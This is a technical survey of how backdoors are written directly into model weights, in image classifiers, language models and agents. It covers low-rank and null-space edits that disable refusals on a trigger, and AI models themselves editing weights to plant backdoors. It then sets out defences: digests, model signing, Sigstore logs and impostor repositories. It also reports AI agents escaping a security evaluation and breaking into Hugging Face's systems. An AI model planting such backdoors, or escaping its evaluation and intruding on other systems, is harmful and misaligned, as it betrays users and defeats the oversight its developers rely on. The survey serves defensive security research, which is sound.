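Pasting a trigger into an image file is easier than showing it to a camera, which may capture it from an angle or in poor light. Qi and colleagues therefore trained another detector on 125 versions of the phoenix, each rotated differently in three dimensions, and varied the size, brightness and position at random. They made this detector two channels wide because the task was harder.

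A test of a physical trigger used a backdoored VGG-16 network and photographs of the trigger in seven scenes, including one where it was on a T-shirt and one where a beer glass distorted it. The attack worked on 75% of the 28 photographs with the trigger, and the network correctly classified all nine without it. These results show that physical triggers can work, but the sample is too small to give a reliable success rate. The backdoor reduced the network's accuracy on clean ImageNet images by 6.19 percentage points, about five times the median loss for the pasted trigger.

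A similar trade-off appeared when the trigger was a photographic filter applied to the whole image. Even with three channels, the detector confused many clean pictures with filtered ones. The unaltered network was 73% accurate on clean images. The attack succeeded 92% of the time when that accuracy was allowed to fall to 63%, but only 18% of the time when it was kept at 70%. Subnet replacement seems best suited to small, distinctive triggers in wide networks.

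The attack worked well in a small test on a network that recognised the faces of ten people. The network's accuracy was 98.9% before the attack and never fell below 98.5% afterwards, and at least 99.7% of the images with the trigger produced the attacker's answer.

### Attacks on classifiers since 2022

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, also run a path one neuron wide through the network, but they calculate the detector instead of training it. The attacker must know the victim's weights but needs no images. The attacker picks a neuron in the first layer, makes it ignore everything outside a small area of the image, and calculates the pattern to which it responds most strongly. This pattern becomes the trigger. After an adjustment to the neuron's bias, its output is

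$$s(x) = \max\left(0,\; c - \sum_n |w_n (x_n - \delta_n)|\right)$$

The sum runs over the pixels in the chosen area. Pixel $n$ has the value $x_n$ in the image and $\delta_n$ in the trigger, and $w_n$ is the neuron's weight for it. An exact copy of the trigger gives the output $c$, which Cao and colleagues set to a small number such as 0.1. Any deviation lowers the output, which soon reaches zero. The later layers amplify any output above zero and pass it to the target class.

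Almost no clean image matches the trigger closely enough to produce a signal. Cao and colleagues prove that when an image produces no signal, the altered network gives the same answer as one with the chosen neurons removed. The attack success rate was 100% in all ten combinations of network and dataset they tried, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than three percentage points. On ImageNet, ResNet-101 lost 2.68 points, less than half the median loss from subnet replacement on the same architecture. The edit took less than a second. But a detector this strict would probably miss a printed trigger, because a photograph never reproduces every pixel exactly.

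Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and mix information across them. When Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) transferred the one-neuron path to such a network in *DF-LoGiT*, the network's accuracy fell to 2% and the attack never succeeded. The mixing diluted the trigger's signal before it reached the part of the network that decides the class.

Shen and colleagues' own method reserves one number in the network's internal summary of the image. The first stage of the altered network writes to that number if the trigger is present. The edits stop the middle stages from overwriting it, and the last stage reads it and raises the target class's score. This method also requires the weights but no images. On three vision transformers, the attack success rate was at least 99.85%, clean accuracy fell by 0.47 to 1.32 points, and the edit took about three milliseconds.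 In another version, the backdoor responds only when at least two of three triggers appear, so a tester who finds only one sees nothing unusual. Shen and colleagues recommend stronger controls on where model files come from and whether anyone has changed them.

These attacks still required someone to work out which weights to change. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* gave that job to language models, which received a network's weights and a description of the desired backdoor but could not run the network or see its training images. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed six of roughly 235,000 weights in a network that reads handwritten digits. Every triggered image then produced the chosen answer, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 94.99%. GPT-6 Astra also changed 83,407 weights, or 0.75%, in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Every triggered image again produced the chosen answer, but accuracy on clean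 images fell from 91.96% to 90.53%.

Three of the other four language models also achieved 100% attack success on the ResNet-18, but they reduced its clean accuracy more. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed the fewest weights, 29,769, yet clean accuracy dropped to 69.47%, so changing few weights does not necessarily preserve accuracy.

### What the edits leave in the file

The three original methods leave different traces in the weights:

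| Attack | Weights that change | Size of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Potentially all of them | At most $\epsilon$, for example 0.005 |
| Hong and colleagues | A few filters per layer, and the weights around 3–10% of the neurons in the final layers | New filter weights stay below the layer's existing maximum |
| Qi and colleagues | One channel per layer and its links to the others | No fixed limit, and most of the changed weights become exactly zero |

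Subnet replacement leaves the most visible trace. Qi and colleagues estimate that the detector takes up less than 0.05% of VGG-16, but cutting its links to the rest of the network changes many more weights. In a layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3-by-3 filters, a one-channel detector uses nine weights, and the attacker sets another 9,198 to zero. Together these are 0.4% of the layer. Banerjee and Aarne's point that zeroed weights are easy to see applies here, at least if someone thinks to look. Handcrafted edits are harder to spot. Hong and colleagues compared the weight distributions of clean and altered models and found no reliable way to tell the models apart.

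A user with an authentic digest of the clean file can detect a backdoor in the weights without looking for such traces. The program calculates its answers from the stored numbers, so any backdoor in them must change at least one bit, and with it the digest. Even the small changes that Garg and colleagues allow are much larger than the smallest change the file can store. In a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 0.05 are about 0.00003 apart, so changing a weight by 0.005 moves it about 160 steps. Editing the six weights in the digit reader would change the digest just as surely as retraining the whole model.

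Garg and colleagues suggest that rounding could conceal a backdoor, because saving weights with fewer bits also changes them slightly. A user who compares two models weight by weight and ignores small differences might therefore miss the backdoor. A digest comparison made before the conversion would still detect the change.

According to Qi and colleagues, comparing the sizes of the original and altered files would also expose overwritten weights. This is doubtful, since replacing numbers with others in the same format doesn't necessarily change a file's size. Hashing the file doesn't detect the version of their attack that swaps in the altered weights during loading.

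## Writing a backdoor into the stored weights of a language model

Changing the weights in one or a few layers can be enough to add a backdoor to a language model, even though the model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. In an image classifier, the backdoor only has to raise one class's score when the trigger appears. The technique for language models comes from model editing, which researchers developed to correct individual facts in a finished model without retraining it.

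### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's list separately. Researchers who edit models treat the feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. In the prompt "The CEO of Apple is", the numbers that represent "CEO of Apple" are the key $k$. The layer multiplies the key by a table of weights $W$ to get the value $Wk$, which leads the later layers to output "Tim Cook".

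To make one key return a new value, an attacker can add a table built from two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$:

$$W' = W + uv^\top \quad\text{so that}\quad W'k = Wk + u\,(v^\top k)$$

The number $v^\top k$ measures how strongly the key points in the direction $v$, and the layer adds that multiple of $u$ to the old value. So $v$ determines which inputs the edit affects, and $u$ determines how the edit changes their values. Mathematicians call such a change low-rank, because a few short lists determine the whole table.

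Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. The later layers call a film review positive if the first number of the value is larger, and negative if the second is. The attacker chooses

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad u = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

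| Input | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary review | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Another ordinary review | (1, 0.1) | (3.2, 1.1) | (3.2, 1.6) |
| A review with the trigger | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 6) |

Only the review with the trigger changes from positive to negative. A key in a real model has thousands of numbers, so there is far more room for a direction that ordinary text hardly uses. Only one weight changed here because $u$ and $v$ contain zeros. A real low-rank edit often changes nearly every weight in the table by a small amount.

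### Fifteen examples

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to treat a backdoor as an edit of this kind. A trigger is harder to edit than a fact because attention mixes the trigger's numbers with those of the surrounding words, so the same trigger produces a different key in every sentence. The researchers therefore put their trigger, a rare nonsense word, into 15 short texts and recorded the key it produced in each. They then calculated changes to three neighbouring layers that made all these keys lead to the chosen answer. They also included the same texts without the trigger in the calculation, so that the model would still answer those correctly.

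They tested the method on GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, using the task of judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. The attack success rate was 100%, and clean accuracy stayed at 57.8%, but this was not much better than guessing, so the model had little accuracy to lose. In a more convincing test, the prompt included a few worked examples, and accuracy was 86.12% before the edit and 86.08% after it. The attack still always succeeded.

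The edit took two minutes. Retraining the model on 67,349 examples, some of them poisoned, took over two hours and gave a similar success rate, but it lowered the score on an unrelated question-answering test by 29%. The edit lowered that score only from 44.5 to 44.3. After fine-tuning on the full set of clean reviews, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-2-XL and 89% of the time on GPT-J, which has six billion weights.

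The method has done much worse on newer models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tried it on three models of one to four billion weights, with two tasks each. The highest of the six attack success rates was 40%, and three were below 2%. The researchers suggest that the many later layers of a modern model dilute an edit to two early ones. The newer models' size, which they also mention, cannot be the reason, because GPT-J is larger than all three. Some of the tests were also weak. One edited model was a poor subject for any attack because it sorted clean news articles into four categories with 29% accuracy, barely above chance.

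### From a first word to an internal direction

Later attackers tried something more ambitious, a trigger that would switch off a chat model's trained refusal of harmful requests. The first such edits made the model begin its answer with an agreeable word, such as "Sure", when the trigger appeared. This often failed because the rest of the model was unchanged, and its safety training still influenced every later token. The answer could begin with "Sure" and then give harmless advice.

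Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, measured how often this happened by subtracting the share of answers that were actually harmful from the share that began with agreement. For Llama-2-7b-chat with an earlier edit called JailbreakEdit, the gap was 43 percentage points.

Their own method, published in April 2026, leaves the opening word alone and changes the model's internal state. They averaged the internal numbers over prompts that the model answers, did the same for prompts that it refuses, and took the difference. This difference is a direction, and pushing the internal state along it makes the model more likely to comply. Researchers had previously added such directions while a model was running, which requires a modified program and affects every input. Yin and colleagues wrote the push into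 the weights and tied it to the trigger with two conditions:

$$W'K = WK + \alpha Z, \qquad W'K_0 = WK_0$$

The columns of $K$ are keys from prompts with the trigger, and those of $K_0$ are keys from prompts without it. Each column of $Z$ is the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The second condition requires the edit to leave the value of every key in $K_0$ unchanged. Each row of the change must therefore lie in the null space of those keys, meaning that it is perpendicular to all of them.

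In the two-number example, suppose the trigger's key is (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with the ordinary key (1, 0). An attacker who copies the trigger's key into $v$ also affects the ordinary review, because $v^\top k$ is 0.6 for it. Its value changes from (3, 1) to (3, 4), so the model calls it negative. If the attacker instead uses $v$ = (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the ordinary key, the ordinary review keeps its value. The triggered review's value still changes from (3.4, 1.4) to (3.4, 5.4), which flips the answer.

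On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the edited model gave harmful answers to 53.5% of harmful requests with the trigger and 2.3% without it, compared with 1.0% and 1.4% for the original model. The edited model kept 98.6% of its score on three general benchmarks. The null-space condition kept the backdoor hidden. When the researchers dropped this condition, the model's safety training was visibly broken: it gave harmful answers to 65.5% of requests with the trigger and 63.7% without the trigger, and it kept only 61.2% of its benchmark score.

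On the other two models, the success rates on the same benchmark were 60.0% and 45.7%. These are well below the near-perfect rates for film reviews, but writing a whole harmful answer is harder than changing one label. The protection for ordinary inputs is also approximate, because Yin and colleagues collected clean keys from about 10,000 prompts and treated the directions these prompts used least as unused. They acknowledge that the protection may be weaker for inputs unlike their sample.

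### AI models as editors

General-purpose AI models can make such edits to language models as well as to image classifiers. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues introduced weight-space programming, in which a language model reads and changes another network's weights to meet a written request. They reported that GPT-6 Astra raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of that model's weights, as Ahmed (2026) recounts in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*.

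The third target in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, besides the digit reader and the ResNet-18, was a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which Wang, Lu and Li had fine-tuned to sort news articles into four categories. The backdoor was supposed to make it label any article ending with a certain word as sports. Again, the five AI editors could not run the model or see any of its data.

| Editor | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
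|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.94% | 94.79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.00% | 94.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.88% | 94.45% |
| Kimi-V3 | 0.94% | 80.73% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.45% | 75.52% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 0.99% | 94.75% |

Only GPT-6 Astra created a backdoor, as it had on the other two targets. It changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the model. Tencent Hy4 changed more than 11 million weights without creating a backdoor, while Kimi-V3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mainly damaged the model. The results come from individual edited models, so they do not show how often any of these editors would succeed on a new attempt.

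Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, got much better results from a version of the same DeepSeek model. Their editor received several hundred labelled reviews and could test each edit on the target before making the next one. In 18 sessions, it edited three language models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights. The backdoor had to make the model call positive reviews negative when the prompt ended with a single § sign. It was not supposed to be triggered by near misses, such as two § signs or one inside the review.

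The mean attack success rate was 99.2%, and it was 97.6% on reviews from a website that the editor had not worked with. An average session took 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost $1.74 in fees for the AI model. In the editor's crude first attempts, near misses raised the error rate by 25 to 55 percentage points. After several rounds of testing and revision, the increase averaged less than four points. This suggests that a cheap editor that can test its work may do better than a stronger one that cannot, though the two studies also used different tasks and target models.

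In 17 of the 18 sessions, the editor made its final change in the model's last block, although nobody had told it where to look. By that block, attention has combined the trigger with its context, so the trigger's key is easier to tell apart from the keys of near misses. The final change was also low-rank in 17 sessions, like the one in the two-number example. In the remaining session, the editor rewrote a single neuron, changing 6,144 of the model's 1.24 billion weights, and the attack success rate was at least 99.8% on reviews from both websites. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) similarly describes harmless edits by AI models as key-value units that respond only in a certain context.

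AI editors can also put backdoors into vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), two Claude models edited five such models and designed the triggers. Each trigger was a faint pattern that changed a pixel's brightness by at most four levels, too little for a person to notice. Three of the edited models screen images for harmful content, and they classified 93% to 100% of harmful images with the trigger as safe. The other two read text in documents, and the attack on them succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Each completed edit cost less than $30, changed less than 0.03% of the weights, and barely affected ordinary performance. Anthropic's safety filter stopped one of the six attempts on the screening models.

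Quantizing the edited models did not reliably disable the backdoors. One backdoor still worked on every triggered image at both eight and four bits per weight. In most other cases, quantization disabled the backdoor but also degraded many of the model's ordinary answers.

### How far these results reach

Most of the models that the AI editors targeted were small. The largest had 4.3 billion weights, while the largest open models have hundreds of billions. Most of the tasks had only a few possible answers, and Liu and colleagues used one fixed prompt layout throughout. The fixed layout may matter, because the edits in the study of harmless changes stopped working when the researchers reworded the prompt. The screening backdoors, however, still worked under content policies that the editor had not seen.

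Other tests of weight-space programming give reason for caution. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) gave AI models 42 tasks in *WeightBench*. None of the models came close to conventional training at repairing a language model. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers without letting it run them. It did some of the arithmetic correctly, but mistook a network trained on satellite photographs for one trained on pictures of animals. AI editors may therefore owe much of their success to trial and error, but a backdoor's victim is no better off if the editor did not understand the weights. A backdoor is also easier than a repair, because it needs only one narrow behaviour and can leave the rest of the model unchanged.

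People can already design edits that work on larger models and cause more dangerous behaviours. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Using only 23 example sessions, they changed seven neurons in an eight-billion-weight model. The edited model produced an attacker's command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions with the trigger, and in none of the test sessions without it. With the same number of examples, a 27-billion-weight model produced the command 51% of the time, and about 2,400 examples raised this to 84%. A short command can download and start a much longer program, so the damage depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on the size of the edit. An AI coding agent came up with the basic idea in February 2026, but the researchers spent months turning it into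 a reliable method.

All these attacks require write access to a copy of the model, and an AI editor does not help an attacker break into a publisher's server. But anyone can download an open model, edit the copy and upload it again, as Mithril Security did in its 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration.

The main change is that an attacker needs less expertise. *BadEdit* already needed only two minutes of computing, but someone had to understand the method and adapt it to each new model. Now a person who can describe the desired behaviour in plain language may be able to get a working edit for a few dollars. This makes access to the file the main obstacle, which is a reason to guard and check the file.

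### What benchmarks miss and a digest does not

Benchmark questions do not contain the trigger, so $v^\top k$ is close to zero. The edited layer therefore returns almost the same value as before, and the model gives the same answer. Across the 18 models that Liu and colleagues tested, the average score on seven multiple-choice benchmarks rose by 0.07 percentage points. The largest average loss on any general test was 1.7 points, on a set of mathematics problems, and much of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.

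Some changes also don't show up in averages, as with the backdoored road-sign network. On clean reviews from the unfamiliar website, the edited Llama models misclassified positive reviews slightly more often and negative ones slightly less often. The two shifts nearly cancelled, so accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, although about 46 of roughly 4,000 answers changed.

Inspecting the size of the weights does not help much either. A common measure is the norm of a table, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In one session the editor changed 22.47 million of the 22.54 million weights in a table, but the change measured by the norm was only 0.54%. Such a small change can have a large effect because its contributions add up when the trigger appears. A key in that model has about 10,000 numbers. If their contributions to $v^\top k$ all have the same sign, the total is about 100 times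 as large as when the signs are random, as they roughly are for unrelated text.

The single-neuron edit, by contrast, altered one table by 8.6%, but it touched so few of the model's weights that an average over the whole model would hardly change. An inspector needs the original weights to measure either edit exactly, and an inspector who has them can compare digests instead.

Either edit would produce a mismatch, however little it changed the benchmark scores or the norm. For the Llama model, which has 1.24 billion weights stored at two bytes each, the comparison takes just over a second at 2 GB per second, far less time than running a set of benchmarks.

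Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that publishers provide file digests and a signed record of how they built each model, so that users need not rely on benchmark scores alone. These measures work best for people who download the original release. Zeng and colleagues point out that users of AI agents often run a version that someone else has quantized, fine-tuned or merged with another model. In the scenario Li and colleagues describe for *BadEdit*, the attacker openly uploads the edited model as a good general-purpose model and can publish a matching digest with it.

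## Signatures and the origin of the reference digest

Publishers often post a model's digest on the same website as the model. An intruder who can replace the model can usually replace the digest too, so that the backdoored file matches it. The Caffe Model Zoo's wiki had this weakness. A user could get the digest another way, such as from the developer in person, but would have to do so again for every release.

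Digital signatures let a user verify the digests of all of a publisher's releases after obtaining one authentic copy of the publisher's public key. The publisher generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. It uses the private key to calculate a signature for each digest, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the digest. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. If the publisher keeps this key on a machine that is not connected to the host, an intruder at the host can replace the model and its digest but cannot sign the new digest.

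Most downloads now use TLS, the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". The server proves that it controls its domain name, and the server and the user's computer encrypt the data and detect any change on the way. This stops an attacker on the network from swapping the file, but it doesn't stop the server from sending a backdoored model or protect the file once it is on the user's disk. TLS also identifies only the website, not the person who uploaded the model.

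### From a list of files to a signature

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it treats a release as one bundle, which may include weights, settings, a tokenizer and even datasets. Signing and checking take five steps:

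1. The publisher's program hashes every file in the release, for example with SHA-256.
2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file, leaving the model files unchanged.
4. The user's program checks the signature and confirms that it comes from the signer the user expects.
5. It hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

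In symbols, a release with files $F_1, \ldots, F_k$ named $n_1, \ldots, n_k$ has the manifest $M$ and signature $\sigma$:

$$M = \big((n_1, H(F_1)), \ldots, (n_k, H(F_k))\big), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}(sk, M)$$

Here $sk$ is the private key. A user who has the public key $pk$ and has downloaded the files $F'_1, \ldots, F'_k$ accepts them only if

$$\text{Verify}(pk, M, \sigma) = \text{true} \quad \text{and} \quad H(F'_i) = H(F_i) \text{ for every } i$$

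An attacker who alters a weight file fails the second test. Changing the manifest to match the altered file makes the first test fail.

One signature for the whole bundle also prevents someone from combining validly signed files that were never meant to work together. Red Hat points out in *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) that this can happen when a publisher signs each file separately. In a demonstration, Red Hat signed a two-billion-weight language model from IBM, verified it, deleted its configuration file and ran the check again. The second check failed, although the weights had not changed.

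Signing takes almost no time because the signature covers only the short manifest. Hashing the weights is the slow part. A publisher who changes one settings file needs to rehash only that file and sign a new manifest.

If the publisher signs a model just before upload, and an employee has already altered the weights during export, the altered version gets a valid signature. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) therefore want developers to sign during training. They recommend checking the signature when the model reaches a host, when someone chooses it for an application, and when someone uses it to build another model. They wrote that hosts such as Kaggle and Hugging Face did not then show that an uploaded model was the one its developers had meant to produce.

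### Keyless signing and the public log

A company with one permanent signing key has to guard it for years. The open-source project Sigstore offers an alternative called keyless signing, which uses a temporary key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the publisher first proves its identity through an existing login service. A certificate authority then issues a certificate that links a new public key to that identity and is valid just long enough to sign one model. The program signs the manifest with the matching private key, which is then no longer needed. Users don't need the publisher's public key in advance, but they need to know which identity to expect and which login service confirms it.

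The signing identity can belong to an automated training job as well as to a person, so training software could sign the weights as it saves them, before any employee handles the file.

Keyless signing shifts trust to the login service, the certificate authority and the security of the publisher's account. An attacker who takes over the account can sign models in the publisher's name. Sigstore records signatures and certificates in a public, append-only log to expose such misuse.

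The log is a hash tree like the one for a large model, with signing records in place of the model's parts. Its operator publishes the root, and anyone who has kept an earlier root can check that the log still contains all the earlier entries. Proving that a log of a billion entries includes a particular signature takes about 30 digests, which is less than a kilobyte. The entry also shows when the publisher signed, so users can verify a model years after the certificate expired by checking that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

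Even with this log, a rogue insider can release a model that appears to come from the company, although Sigstore suggests otherwise. The company will find out if it watches the log, but users may have downloaded the model by then. Someone with the publisher's key or account could also log signatures for two models and send one of them to a single victim. Google (2025) states that the system rules out such split-view attacks, in which one victim receives a different model from everyone else, but the log would reveal the attack only if somebody noticed the extra entry.

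### Five ways to deliver the wrong model

| What happens | Does TLS help? | Does a signature help? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the file in transit | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder replaces the file at the host | No | Yes, if the intruder cannot sign |
| A thief signs a tampered model with the publisher's key | No | No, but a log can reveal the theft |
| The host supplies an old signed version as new | No | Only if the user knows which version is current |
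| An impostor signs a tampered model under a similar name | No | Only if the user knows the right identity |

A signature adds little protection in transit when the user downloads the model directly from its publisher over TLS. It is more useful when the model passes through a mirror site, a company's internal server or a portable disk, because the user then has no encrypted connection to the publisher.

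An intruder who breaks into the host cannot forge the publisher's signature but can delete it, so the user's software has to reject unsigned models from any publisher that normally signs. Signatures give weaker protection if the host does the signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a system being tested by Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, that signs each model during upload using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Authors don't have to learn anything new, so many more of them would probably have their models signed. But an intruder who controlled the host's login system might be able to sign a backdoored model in any author's name. The public log would record the signature, but the author would have to monitor the log to find it.

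Someone who steals a permanent signing key can sign tampered models until the publisher withdraws the key and users hear about it. Keyless signing has no permanent key to steal, so an attacker has to control the signer's account at the moment of signing. A broken signature algorithm would be worse than a stolen key because it would affect every publisher that used the algorithm. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in December 2026 may include one that breaks a signature algorithm.

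A signature normally remains valid after a publisher withdraws a model. Suppose a developer discovers a backdoor in version 1 and releases a clean version 2. The files of version 1 still match their signed manifest, so a dishonest host can keep supplying them as the latest release. The log records when the developer signed version 1 but not whether a newer version exists. The OpenSSF format has a section for extra information, where a version number could go, but Maruseac and colleagues described support for it as still to come. A version number would help only users who knew the current one. The developer could publish a signed list of current versions that expires every few days, so that a host could not use an old list for long. A user who has recorded the digest of version 2 is also safe from this substitution.

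### Impostors with valid signatures

An impostor can distribute an altered model under a name that resembles the original publisher's. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes a 2023 demonstration in which their company, Mithril Security, made a low-rank edit to the weights of GPT-J-6B, a language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited model's accuracy on a benchmark of toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1%. The company uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not disclose the edit, according to the AI Incident Database. Hugging Face disabled the page after the company made the demonstration public.

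Mithril Security could have signed this model under its own identity, and the signature would have been valid. A signature check confirms that a particular identity signed particular files, so it will succeed for users who copy the expected identity from the impostor's page. They need to get the expected identity from somewhere else, such as the developer's own website or a list their employer maintains.

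Huynh and Hardouin thought impersonation was fairly easy to defend against, because it depended on the user making a mistake and only EleutherAI's administrators could upload to its real account. However, in autumn 2026 the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face that posed as small versions of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the most popular had 28,412 downloads. That repository contained no model, only a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Hugging Face's automatic scans missed it, and 19 of the repositories appeared within days of Hugging Face removing an earlier batch.

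These attackers used malicious code, so they did not need to alter weights. The download count does not measure how many machines were infected, but it does show that an unknown account attracted many downloads by using a familiar model name. If Alibaba had signed its releases and users' software had accepted only Qwen models with that signature, the software would have rejected all 31.

Even a correctly spelled name can retrieve a model uploaded by the wrong person. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name followed by the model's own name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old name, and programs that requested the original by name would download the replacement.

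Users might notice an interruption if the original model had disappeared for a while. But if the author had transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirected requests to the new address, so users would notice nothing. When a stranger registered the old name and uploaded a model there, the redirection stopped and users received the stranger's model instead.

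Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both platforms' catalogues still offered models from deleted Hugging Face accounts. The researchers registered some of the deleted account names, uploaded models containing their own code, and gained access to the machines on which the platforms ran them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names a stranger could claim. Altered weights would have reached users by the same route as the researchers' code.

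After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared. Saraf and Balassiano advise users to request an exact version by its commit identifier, which Hugging Face's version-control system calculates from the repository's contents and history. A stranger who takes over the name cannot feasibly create a different model with the same identifier, so the request would fail. For important systems, they recommend keeping a checked copy in storage the user controls.

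A signature would also stop this attack if the user had recorded the original developer's key or company identity. An identity based only on the account name might not stop it, because the name's new owner could appear to be the same signer. To prevent this, a host that signs for its users would have to retire old names permanently or give each account a number that it never reuses.

### Converted and quantized copies

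Whoever quantizes or converts a model has to sign the new copy, because its digests no longer match the original publisher's manifest. In NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, for example, one of the signed models is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue. NVIDIA's signature lets users confirm that they have the files NVIDIA published. To check whether those files match Meta's release, they would need a digest or signature from Meta.

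A signed record of the conversion can connect a quantized copy to the original model. C2PA, a coalition known for its standard for recording the origin of photographs and videos, proposes such records in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. The record for a fine-tuned model lists the base model and the new training data as ingredients. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only with a particular model, gets a similar record. A converter could make one for a quantized copy, so that users could trace the copy to the original's digest. One of C2PA's examples uses SHA-1, but the records need a stronger hash function.

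Such a record identifies the model that was converted but does not prove that the converter made no other changes. Suppose an intruder takes over a service that quantizes popular models. The service downloads a clean model, verifies its signature and quantizes it. The intruder's program then adds a backdoor, and the service signs the result. Users see a valid signature from a service they trust and a record that correctly identifies the original. The digest differs from the original's, but users expect this because quantization changes the parameters.

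The intruder could do this to every model that passed through the service, since some of the edits described earlier take only minutes or seconds. Altering only one customer's copies would be harder for others to discover. Users could detect either attack by repeating the quantization if the service published its exact software version and settings. Two independent services could also quantize the same model in the same way and publish their digests, which would force an attacker to compromise both.

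### What Hugging Face checked after the intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a security evaluation at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and had verified its own published software as clean. It followed this with a technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

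According to the summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents had obtained write access to some of Hugging Face's source code. Hugging Face reviewed the code and found no unauthorised changes. It also checked its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) against reference digests, and they matched.

The company's statement about models is harder to assess because its disclosure doesn't include how it examined them, and noze's summary doesn't mention any comparison of digests for model files. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against reading too much into such findings, because a company can find no unauthorised release even when an intruder had the access to make one. Write access to source code is different from write access to stored models, and nothing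 published so far suggests that the agents altered a model. But finding no evidence of tampering is a weaker result than matching every model to a digest from before the intrusion.

The intrusion began on 9 July, so anyone with a digest or a full copy of a model from before that date could have compared it with a new download. Developers could have compared the hosted files with their originals. Users who had only the digests on Hugging Face's website would have had to trust the systems of the company the agents had broken into. With the developer's signature, and a key or identity obtained elsewhere, they could have checked a model without waiting for the company's investigation.

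### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it describes itself as the first major model host to offer signing. OpenSSF counts Kaggle as another host that has adopted its format, but also calls the work there an experiment and a prototype. In April 2025, Red Hat was still hoping for integration with Hugging Face.

Hugging Face matters most because of its size. In September 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reported that the company held more than three million models and that NVIDIA had agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion. The purchase might extend NVIDIA's signing practice to a much larger collection, though only the developers can vouch for most of those models. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains how organisations can adopt signatures in stages. There seem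 to be no reliable public figures on how many developers sign their models.

Checking signatures is still mostly up to the user. For a model from NVIDIA's catalogue, the user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs a separate program to verify them. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. An intruder who controlled that service might be able to replace all three, and a first-time user would see the check succeed. Users who had saved the certificate earlier, or who compared it with a copy from another source, would notice the change.

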